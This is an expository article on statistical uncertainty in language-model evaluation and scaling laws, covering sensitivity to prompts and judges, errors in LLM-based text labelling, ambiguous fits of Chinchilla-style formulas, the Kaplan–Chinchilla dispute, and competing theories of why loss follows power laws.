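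Temperature needs slightly different treatment because evaluators choose it deliberately and have no reason to average over every possible setting. Changing it made almost no difference to the average safety ratings, but Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy on mathematics problems change by up to 15 points as they varied it from 0 to 1. If a theory isn't about one particular temperature, its supporters should show that the result holds at others.

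### Research conclusions that depend on the labelling model

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, then test hypotheses on the labels. For example, they might test whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) checked how often the choice of model and prompt changes the result of such a test. They took 37 labelling tasks from published research and set up 2,361 hypotheses. They ran the same statistical test for each hypothesis on human labels and on labels from 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task.

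The largest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. By the same measure, conclusions picked at random would be wrong about 62% of the time. The most common mistake was missing a real difference.

Some of these errors arise only because p was, say, 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, although the two sets of labels hardly disagree. Error rates approached 70% when p was near 0.05. However, Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so ordinary research data may be harder to label. The models they used, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are well behind today's. Better models made fewer mistakes, but labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in error rates,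 compared with 21% for the task.

By choosing the model and prompt, someone could nearly always get the answer they wanted. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. This is not very surprising, since there were nearly 100 combinations, each with its own chance of a false alarm. More seriously, for 68% of the real differences, some combination gave a significant difference in the opposite direction. Random labeling errors would mostly make a real difference harder to detect, so a significant reversal suggests that a model mislabels the two groups of texts in different ways.

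No style of prompt reliably prevented this. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in error rates. A small set of human labels protected better against false alarms. With only 100 human labels, researchers found a difference that wasn't there about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. The human labels don't share the model's bias, though a sample of 100 will miss many real differences.

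### When a fixed prompt and judge are fair

Evaluators often reply that this variation doesn't matter for comparisons, because every model faces the same prompt and judge. They are right if the claim is only about that prompt and judge. For example, a company that will use one prompt in its product needs to know which model works best with that prompt. Messing agrees that in that case the evaluator should resample only the questions, and that the wider error band would be too cautious.

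The reply also works for a broader claim if the prompt and judge shift every model's score equally. A judge that gives every model 3 extra points doesn't change the gap between two models. But shifts particular to one model, with standard deviation w, add 2w²/V to the variance of the gap, and neither pairing nor extra questions will remove them.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing estimated w at 3.5 points for the agent's scaffold. If two models are tested with only one scaffold, the gap between their scores therefore has an extra standard error of 4.9 points. The leaderboard's published uncertainty bands overlapped for 12 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, and for all 16 once Messing included uncertainty from the scaffold and the choice of tasks. A 5-point lead may be a good reason to choose a model for use with that scaffold, but it is weak evidence that the model is better in general.

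The plastic-bottle experiment allows a rough estimate of how often the choice of prompt could change a ranking. For originality, differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance and particular pairings of model and prompt for 12%. If both follow bell curves, scoring models on one randomly chosen prompt would reverse the order of about one in six pairs, compared with their average scores over all prompts. The reversed pairs would mostly be models with similar averages.

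Kirouane and Petrocheilos found two such reversals. In one, all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model scored lower than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points on average, so training seemed to have damaged an ability. When they asked the same 300 questions but told the models to reply with only a letter, the fine-tuned versions scored 1.7 points higher than the original. Repeating the result across 12 versions had ruled out chance differences between training seeds, but not the effect of the answer format.

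The other reversal came from the translation of the questions. The original model scored 2.0 points higher than a fine-tuned version on 250 mathematics problems that people had translated into Greek, but 4.6 points lower on 1,095 machine-translated problems. Both models answered the same problems, but the machine translations and the fine-tuning data came from the same family of commercial models, so the fine-tuned version had probably adapted to that family's style of Greek.

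Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and prompt format for each model separately, so that an unsuitable setting doesn't lower any model's score. This is sensible for measuring what each model can do, but trying more settings makes a lucky high score more likely. The best of 27 equally good attempts will, on average, score about two standard deviations too high. Meta tried that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score, according to research that Messing cites. Messing projects that if one language model with one prompt replaced the human voters, choosing the best of 27 could add 41 points to a model's rating, even with 3,464 comparisons per model. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce that to 7 points. Evaluators who tune the settings for each model can avoid most of this inflation by choosing the settings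 on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

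## Scaling laws that fit the same data and forecast different results

A company can train a small model many times to see how much its results vary, but it can usually afford to train its largest model only once. To plan that model, developers rely on a scaling law fitted to smaller ones. The most widely used formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built with its help:

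L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly.

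Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the five constants from Hoffmann's data. Their values predict a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the sum is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The floor, E, makes up 92% of that, so forecasts for larger models depend mostly on its value.

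To fit the formula, researchers compare its prediction with the measured loss of every run, using a logarithmic scale so that errors count as percentages. The penalty is based on the square of the error for errors below about 0.1%, but grows only in proportion to the error above that, so a few bad runs can't dominate the fit. The average penalty is the misfit, which researchers call the fitting loss. A search program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until it can't reduce the misfit. It may stop at constants that are better than any nearby values but not the best overall, so Hoffmann's procedure starts from 4,500 guesses and keeps the best result.

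### A narrow band from an assumed formula

Suppose the company trains ten models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of computing power, with the largest using 100 times as much as the smallest. Each measured loss has random noise of 0.5%. The company wants to forecast the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much computing power as the largest of the ten.

Its analyst first tries a pure power law, L = A/C^a, where C is computing power. This is a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, and the standard error of a forecast from a straight line is

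s√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²),

where s is the noise, n is the number of runs, x is the natural logarithm of computing power, x̄ is its average over the runs and x* is its value for the planned model. The largest run lies 2.3 above the average and a factor of 300 adds another 5.7, so x* − x̄ is 8.0. The sum of squares is 21.6. The standard error is therefore 0.5% × √(0.1 + 64.1/21.6), or about 0.9%. The forecast goes further beyond the data than the data themselves extend, yet its standard error is less than twice the noise in a single run.

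Now suppose the true curve has a floor of 1.7, and the rest of the loss halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power, from 1.6 at the smallest run to 0.8 at the largest. The planned model's true loss is then 2.04. The straight line forecasts 1.76, still with a standard error of 0.9%, so the true loss falls far outside its error band. Yet the line accounts for about 99% of the variation in the ten measured losses.

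If the analyst adds an unknown floor to the formula, the standard error of the forecast rises to about 3.5%, because the ten runs determine the floor only to within about 0.2. The first formula left out this uncertainty by assuming that the floor was zero. A 3.5% error matters because the curve is so flat at that scale that changing the loss by 3.5% takes roughly a fourfold change in computing power.

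An analyst who knew the noise level and tested the ten results for curvature would have about a 90% chance of detecting it. With twice the noise, the chance would be little more than a third. One further run, with ten times the computing power of the largest so far, could distinguish the straight line from the true curve and would need far less computing power than the planned model. At that scale, the straight line predicts a loss of 2.16 and the true curve gives 2.27, a gap of 5%, or ten times the noise.

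### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even when researchers agree on the formula, the data may not determine its constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for this problem in four published data sets: 123 runs from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from a study at Apple and 81 from an open project called Delphi. They fitted each data set with the standard procedure, then searched for other values of the five constants that fit at least as well. Of these fits, they kept the two with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest run's computing power.

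The two fits in each pair gave very different estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss. One estimate was 14 times the other on the least ambiguous data set and 146 times the other on the most ambiguous. Both fits were at least as good, by the standard procedure's own criterion, as the fit it had returned.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. If the search program stops well above the lowest possible misfit, many other fits will match or beat its result. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the standard fits had misfits between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Using more starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

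The rest of the spread comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even if the search were perfect. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed a search method that guaranteed how close its result was to the minimum. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss or leaves it unchanged. For any box of possible values, the corner where every constant is lowest then gives the lowest predictions, and the opposite corner gives the highest. From these, the program calculates a misfit that no values in the box can beat. If that misfit is worse than the best fit found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats, until no remaining box could improve the best fit by more than a chosen amount.

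They tried this on ten invented data points with 2% noise, using the simpler formula E + A/C^a. The misfits of two fitted curves were within 0.12% of each other, but at 300 times the largest run, the curves' forecasts of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Poor optimisation can't explain that difference, because the search proved that the better curve's misfit was within 0.02% of the minimum.

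The program could prove each end of the range of forecasts in under a minute with three constants, but five constants at the required precision took too much computation. The figures of 14 and 146 therefore come from an ordinary search, which may have missed more extreme fits. Both figures reflect the two causes combined.

A range of near-optimal fits is also not a confidence interval. Mlodozeniec and Frei included every fit within 1% of the minimum in the invented case, but they didn't derive that tolerance from the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve of known width and the misfit is a sum of squares, a 95% band for a forecast includes every fit whose sum, divided by the noise variance, is within 1.96² = 3.84 of the minimum. The minimum, divided the same way, averages the number of runs minus the number of constants. For ten runs and three constants this is 7, so the band should include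 fits up to about 55% above the minimum, and a 1% tolerance is far too strict. For 123 runs and five constants the limit is about 3%, and for 1,000 runs it is 0.4%, so 1% would be too lenient. These figures are only a rough guide because the standard penalty isn't a plain sum of squares, but they suggest that data sets of this size can't reject a fit 2% above the minimum and clearly reject one 180% above it.

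Neither kind of band accounts for the possibility that the formula is wrong. The curve behind the invented data is a power law with no floor that becomes less steep partway through the data. At 300 times the largest run, it gives a loss of about 0.045. For fits within 1% of the minimum, the proven range of forecasts at that scale is 0.120 to 0.239. All of these fits predict more than two and a half times the true loss, because the formula can imitate the bend only by adding a floor.

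Mlodozeniec and Frei also acknowledge that each published data point comes from a single training run, so a different training seed could have changed both the best fit and the range around it.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws concerned how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget C a larger model has to train on less text. Putting D = C/6N into the Chinchilla formula and minimising the loss gives

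N^(a+b) = (aA/bB)(C/6)^b,

so the best model size grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had put this exponent at 0.73. With ten times the computing power, a developer following their law would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5, which means increasing both by a factor of 3.2.

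Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with their recommended balance of model size and training data, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar computing power. That was good evidence for their advice, but it didn't explain why Kaplan's team had found a different exponent. Hoffmann's team suspected the learning-rate schedule (how the size of each adjustment to the weights changes during training), which Kaplan's team hadn't matched to the length of each run.

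Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced a law close to Kaplan's original one, which had an exponent of 0.88 before an adjustment brought it down to 0.73. Then they changed one part of the method at a time, keeping the earlier corrections. On one of their two data sets, the exponent moved like this:

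| Method | Exponent | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |

Hoffmann's explanation accounts for only 0.03 of the difference, and the last row reaches 0.50 without any learning-rate decay. Most of the change came from correcting choices that had distorted the results of small models. Leaving out the last layer understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models.

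All five fits had an R² above 0.99, meaning the formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation. All five bands were narrow, and the first four excluded 0.50. A handicap that fades smoothly as models grow changes the line's slope without scattering the points around it, so neither the quality of the fit nor the width of the band reveals it.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation that needs fewer causes. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was right and used it to simulate the results of 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range Kaplan had studied. They counted parameters as Kaplan did, leaving out the embedding layers, which convert between tokens and numbers. A power law fitted to this simulated data has an exponent close to 0.73. Both teams could therefore have been measuring the same curve,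 with Kaplan's team fitting a straight line to a curved part of it.

Pearce and Song's simulation shows that counting and small models could have produced Kaplan's figure, while Porian and colleagues tested the effect of changing the training itself. Both teams attribute Kaplan's result partly to the way his team counted, but they disagree about how much else was needed to produce it. One reason is that Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began by reproducing the unadjusted one. Both teams' results support 0.5 as the better guide for large models.

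Hoffmann's team estimated the exponent in three ways, and the method that fits the loss formula gave a band from 0.454 to 0.455. Taken literally, that band rules out the study's main conclusion that the exponent is about 0.5. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. Their fit gives an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and an 80% band about 50 times as wide as the published one. They calculate that a band as narrow as Hoffmann's would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

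One of Hoffmann's co-authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped too early. To estimate the uncertainty, the team had refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data, and each time the program stopped near its starting point. The mistake affected the recommendation as well as the uncertainty band. The fitted constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the team's other two methods implied about 20, the ratio the team used. The corrected fit also gives about 20.

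*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later read the same figure more precisely and again found a band more than 40 times as wide as the published one, centered on 0.50. Even the corrected band is narrow enough to decide between the two laws, since Kaplan's 0.73 lies 12 standard errors above Besiroglu's estimate. But that band covers only random error, and the dispute over Kaplan's exponent had been about systematic error.

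### Comparing two designs with small models

Many researchers have concluded from this history that small models don't reliably predict how large ones will perform. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the usual problem is poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best.

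With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64 the law was clear but its forecasts were poor, and only with 256 were they accurate. Small models need this much tuning because fewer configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four configurations therefore gives a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Light tuning makes small models look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of size.

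How the researchers counted parameters made little difference to the fitted loss. That doesn't contradict Porian and colleagues, who were estimating the best balance between model size and data. The loss hardly changes near that balance, so a small error in the loss formula can greatly change the recommended model size.

Good tuning doesn't make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law separately to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the floor, E. At large enough scales, the terms A/N^a and B/D^b almost disappear, leaving E. Comparing two designs at those scales therefore means comparing two estimates of E, the constant that is hardest to estimate from small models.

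They applied this to the placement of normalisation layers in transformers, a choice that had taken the field years to settle. Transformers are the standard kind of language model, and these layers keep the numbers passing through the model in a manageable range. The original design placed them after each block of computation (post-norm), while most later models place them before it (pre-norm). The researchers trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with at least 128 configurations at each size. By their figures, the whole experiment used about as much computing power as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

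Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. Beyond that range, the fitted curves were forecast to cross eventually, with post-norm coming out ahead, if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared one. The two versions forecast the largest models about equally well, so the data couldn't be used to choose between them.

It is reasonable to argue that the two designs share a floor, since both learn from the same text and its unpredictability doesn't depend on the model. But a design might have its own limits that no amount of size or data would remove. Lourie and colleagues didn't rely on the distant forecast to choose pre-norm. They chose it because it was better where the curves were most reliable and easier to tune at every step. The field eventually made the same choice, though they knew this before they began. They say that more tuning would have improved the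 post-norm results, so part of the measured gap may not come from the design.

### Testing the formulas on larger runs

A fairer way to choose between formulas is to fit each one to the smaller runs and see how well it forecasts larger ones. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, did this for the Chinchilla formula and a version with one extra constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

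When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. That is the only value of k for which the benefit of a bigger model doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

On the team's own grid of runs, both formulas predicted held-out models inside the fitted range very well, with R² values of 0.992 and 0.998. But when forecasting three models trained with about ten times the computing power of any run in the grid, the Chinchilla formula was wrong by 5.2% on average and the linked formula by 0.7%. This gap would have been hard to predict from the R² values alone. On another group's grid, the errors for the most distant models were nearly equal, at 2.5% and 2.3%, and the linked formula also did no better on the original Chinchilla data. The extra constant is clearly worth trying, but results from three large models at one laboratory aren't enough to establish the link as a general law.

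Videau and colleagues also tested forecasts on the second grid. They divided it into 14 groups by the ratio of data to model size, held out the eight runs in each that used the most compute, and fitted a single formula to all the remaining runs. The linked formula forecast the 112 held-out runs with an average error of 0.6%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. Fitting a separate power law to each group, as some developers do, gave an error of 1.0%. Even this method, the simplest of the three, works well for a developer who plans to scale up a fixed recipe.

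Longer forecasts have succeeded too. Delphi's makers held back seven large runs, the biggest with nearly 300 times the computing power of any run used in the fit. Their scaling laws extrapolated that far, according to the title of their report, which Mlodozeniec and Frei cite. This is compatible with the finding that equally good fits to Delphi's data can give very different forecasts. Predicting several held-out runs correctly is strong evidence for a team's whole procedure, including whatever led it to choose one fit among many, but weaker evidence for the individual constants in that fit.

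On the second grid, the Chinchilla formula puts the floor at 0.45 and the linked formula puts it at 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the floor is almost zero. A value of k below 1 makes the curve flatten more slowly, so the linked formula can match the same losses with a lower floor, and none of the runs was large enough to reveal the true one. The recommended number of training tokens per parameter also differs about tenfold between the two formulas at ten times the computing power covered by the data.

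Other researchers have tried formulas that can bend more than once. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws end to end:

y = E + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × …

Here y is the error or loss and x is the quantity that researchers increase, such as data or computing power. Each bracket adds a break at x = d, where the slope changes by c, and f sets how gradual the change is. With enough breaks the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so the researchers judged it by how well it predicted held-out data. It was the best of five formulas on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks.

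Results on other data are less favourable to the broken law. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kinds of formula on 192 curves from language models. The broken law's typical error was about 10%, while that of an ordinary power law with a floor was about 5%. On 16 curves in which the error rises for a while before falling again, the broken law did better, with a typical error of about 5% compared with 11% for the power law. The extra breaks help when the curve has them, but otherwise the formula can fit noise as a break.

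Forecasts depend on a formula's structure as well as its number of constants. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the broken law to several quantities at once, such as model size, data and training settings. On loss data from the Chinchilla study, the extended law's typical forecast error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard formula. The paper also tested three simplified versions that can, in principle, match the same curves equally well. The full formula was best on 8 of 9 language tasks, apparently because it builds in more of the regularities seen in earlier scaling curves.

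A flexible formula still can't forecast a break from data far from that break. The 2026 study used a task in which a network must discover which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer, and training shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The researchers simulated this task without noise, as if averaging over infinitely many training runs. Even then, Caballero and colleagues could forecast past a break only when some fitted points were close enough to it. A flat stretch of results is ambiguous for the same reason. Lee and colleagues note that the model's error may be approaching its floor or may be about to fall sharply.

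## Rival explanations of scaling laws and of sudden gains in ability

Researchers can use a scaling law to forecast a larger model's loss without knowing why loss falls as a power law. They have proposed several mechanisms, and they usually support a mechanism by showing that it predicts an exponent close to a measured value.

If the exponent is α, a tenfold increase in resources multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−α). For model size, Kaplan's team reported an exponent of 0.076, using a formula with no floor, so ten times the parameters would remove 16% of the whole loss. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.35, so the same increase would remove 55% of the loss above the floor.

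### Mechanisms that produce a power law

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the geometry of the data. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of those ways is the intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network divides the space of realistic inputs into small regions and fits a flat surface in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions and parameters, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/d). A flat surface misses a smooth curved one by an amount proportional to the width squared, and the loss is proportional to the square of the miss. This gives

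L − E ∝ N^(−4/d).

Testing the formula requires an estimate of d that doesn't come from the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan got one from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's internal activations. When they trained small networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/α was almost equal to the measured dimension. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of training data. The exponents on their artificial tasks also matched 4/d, but they call the relationship "less clear" on standard image collections.

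Another explanation is based on how often features occur in the data. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) imagines a learner that only memorises. Each example has one feature, and the learner answers correctly if it has seen that feature before. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), much as words do. After n examples, the learner has seen most features with frequencies above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+a)) most common ones. The error rate is the total frequency of the remaining features, which is proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)).

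*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces features with skills, such as continuing a numbered list. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters and models learn the most frequently used skills first, the loss falls as N^(−a) with model size N and as D^(−a/(1+a)) with the amount of data D. Testing this requires estimating how quickly frequency declines from the most used skills to the least used.

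*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes scaling laws to how models represent concepts internally. A language model must represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many other concepts, as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another. In a model of width m, the space has m dimensions and the squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m, so the loss from interference falls as 1/m. The scaling exponent for width should therefore be 1 unless feature frequencies are very uneven.

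Two accounts from 2026 disagree about the exponent for training data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent from two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards a limit as n^(−γ). With P training tokens, a model can detect only correlations stronger than about 1/√P, so it can use about P^(1/(2β)) earlier tokens. The remaining loss then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), with no free parameters.

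Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponent is 1/3 for a wide range of texts. They attribute this to softmax, the function language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities. Learning slows predictably as those probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. They also predict an exponent of 1/3 for parameters, reasoning that width and depth each contribute a loss inversely proportional to their size, and that the number of parameters grows as width squared times depth.

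### What the measured exponents exclude

The accounts' predictions can be compared with measurements on language models. Hoffmann's team published an exponent of 0.28 for training data, and the corrected value is 0.37.

| Account | Resource | Formula | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | Parameters | 4/d | 0.044 or less (d at least 90) | 0.076 |
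| Frequency of skills | Parameters | a | 0.24 ± 0.2 or more | 0.083 |
| Superposition | Width | 1 | 1 | 0.91 ± 0.04; 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Statistics of the text | Training tokens | γ/(2β) | 0.14–0.19 | 0.28 or 0.37 |
| Fixed exponents | Training tokens | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.28 or 0.37 |
| Fixed exponents | Parameters | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.35 ± 0.02 |

The dimension account fails if the exponent must equal 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. Their method usually underestimates dimensions above about 20, so the true mismatch is probably larger. They point out that 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. If the data divide into independent parts, for instance, only the part with the most dimensions affects the exponent. But with a dimension of 90, the limit rules out only exponents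 below 0.044, so it is consistent with 0.076, 0.35 and almost any other exponent that researchers have reported for language models.

Sharma and Kaplan could have claimed a better match by using the first attention layer. Its dimension was roughly 50 to 80, which includes the 53 they needed, while a single passage of text gave about 7. They didn't use that layer because it wasn't the right place to measure what the model needs for predicting the next token. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) instead starts from the exponents. It assumes the formula 2/d and calculates a dimension of 26 from Kaplan's exponent and 5.7 from Chinchilla's. Any exponent would yield some dimension, so this is an interpretation of the exponents and doesn't test the theory.

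The numerator isn't settled either. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) also derives 2/d. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), Zhao and Ren show that the numerator depends on how smooth the target function is, how well the network reuses its parameters and which loss researchers use. If someone could choose those values after seeing the exponent, the theory could fit a wide range of exponents.

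The evidence for the frequency account has a very wide error band. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 on six Pythia models, a public series of language models in different sizes. If the account is right, that exponent implies a slope of −1.083 when skill frequency is plotted against rank on logarithmic scales. To test this, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the weights of the smallest model, and treated each group as a skill. They estimated the slope at −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

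That result implies an exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.35 both lie in this range, so either would have seemed to confirm the account. The sorting method is also biased, giving a slope of about −1.1 on an artificial task where the true slope was −1.4. Michaud and colleagues themselves call the measurement "quite imprecise".

Controlled experiments are more encouraging. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) compares Hutter's formula with measured exponents for five settings of the frequency distribution. The predicted exponents ranged from 0.231 to 0.524 and the measured ones from 0.240 to 0.550, with an average error of 0.015. The mechanism therefore works when the data have the required structure, but language has not yet been shown to have that structure.

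The superposition prediction is much more precise, and it nearly matches the data. Liu and colleagues found a width exponent of 0.91 across four families of language models and inferred 0.88 for Chinchilla. If the quoted uncertainties are standard errors, each value is about two standard errors below the predicted value of 1. This gap may not be serious, because the models also get deeper as they get wider, and the prediction covers only the loss due to width. The measured overlaps between directions also fell roughly as 1/m, as the mechanism requires.

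These results rule out a version of the account in which models represent common tokens perfectly and ignore rare ones. Token frequencies in text have an exponent close to 1, and in that case this version predicts a width exponent near zero. But a width exponent near 1 doesn't prove that superposition causes the scaling. Bahri and colleagues derive the same exponent for networks that are very wide compared with their training set. It arises because random variation in what such networks learn shrinks as 1/m. Large language models are not that wide compared with their training sets, but you couldn't tell this from the exponent alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

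Some of the accounts may be compatible. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) finds that, for data whose components decline in importance according to a power law, the intrinsic dimension is inversely proportional to the power law's exponent. A low dimension and a steep decline in importance could then be two descriptions of the same data.

### Straight lines on logarithmic scales

Many curves other than power laws look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. For this reason, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman warned in 2009 that studies of how often events of different sizes occur should not follow the common practice of treating a straight line as evidence of a power law. They recommended comparing the power law's fit with the fits of specific alternatives.

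Suppose that loss is proportional to N^(−0.076) and is measured over a hundredfold range of model sizes, across which it falls by 30%. A rival formula, in which every tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by the same absolute amount, can stay within 1% of the power law over the whole range and would account for more than 99% of the variation. But for a model 100 times larger than any in the data, it predicts a loss 19% lower than the power law does, and at much larger sizes it predicts a negative loss, which is impossible. The two formulas are easier to distinguish with a wider range of data. Over a 100,000-fold range, such as Sharma and Kaplan cite for GPT-type models, even a well-fitted rival differs from the power law by up to 8%.

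If the loss has a floor, only the loss above that floor should follow a straight line, so a straight line in the total loss is a bad sign. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the six Pythia results, which Michaud and colleagues had fitted without a floor. Adding a floor nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. With the new exponent, the frequency account should have predicted a slope of around −1.16 for the skills instead of −1.08. The measured slope of −1.24 agrees with both predictions.

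Barkeshli and colleagues also compared power laws with exponential curves. For the effect of data, the power law's mean squared error was at least 50 times smaller in every experiment. This is good evidence against an exponential, but an exponential flattens so quickly that it is one of the easier alternatives to rule out.

### Predictions on which the accounts differ

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 random links. The loss fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, even though neither the points nor the steps between them had power-law frequencies. The points also have no obvious smooth geometry for a transformer to divide into regions.

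A power law in the data is therefore not necessary for a power law in the loss. Hutter had already found in theory that even exponentially distributed features give the memorising learner an error proportional to 1/n. But the exponents for random walks are much higher than those for language, so a power law in the data could still explain why the exponents for language are so low.

The accounts also differ on whether changing the training text should change the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same kind of small model on three kinds of generated text. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 for text that preserved only the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer one. It was also about 0.5 for real text. These results are evidence against accounts in which the exponent doesn't depend on the details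 of the data.

Liu and Gore could reply that their mechanism requires fairly confident predictions, and that text built from word pairs is hard to predict. They accept that exponents depend on the data as long as predictions remain spread over many tokens. But another experiment on real text gave a data exponent of 0.51, far from 1/3, and it varied by only about 0.02 between model sizes. They could still say that two-layer models are too small for their formula. Their account would be easier to test if they specified in advance how large a model must be and how confident its predictions must be.

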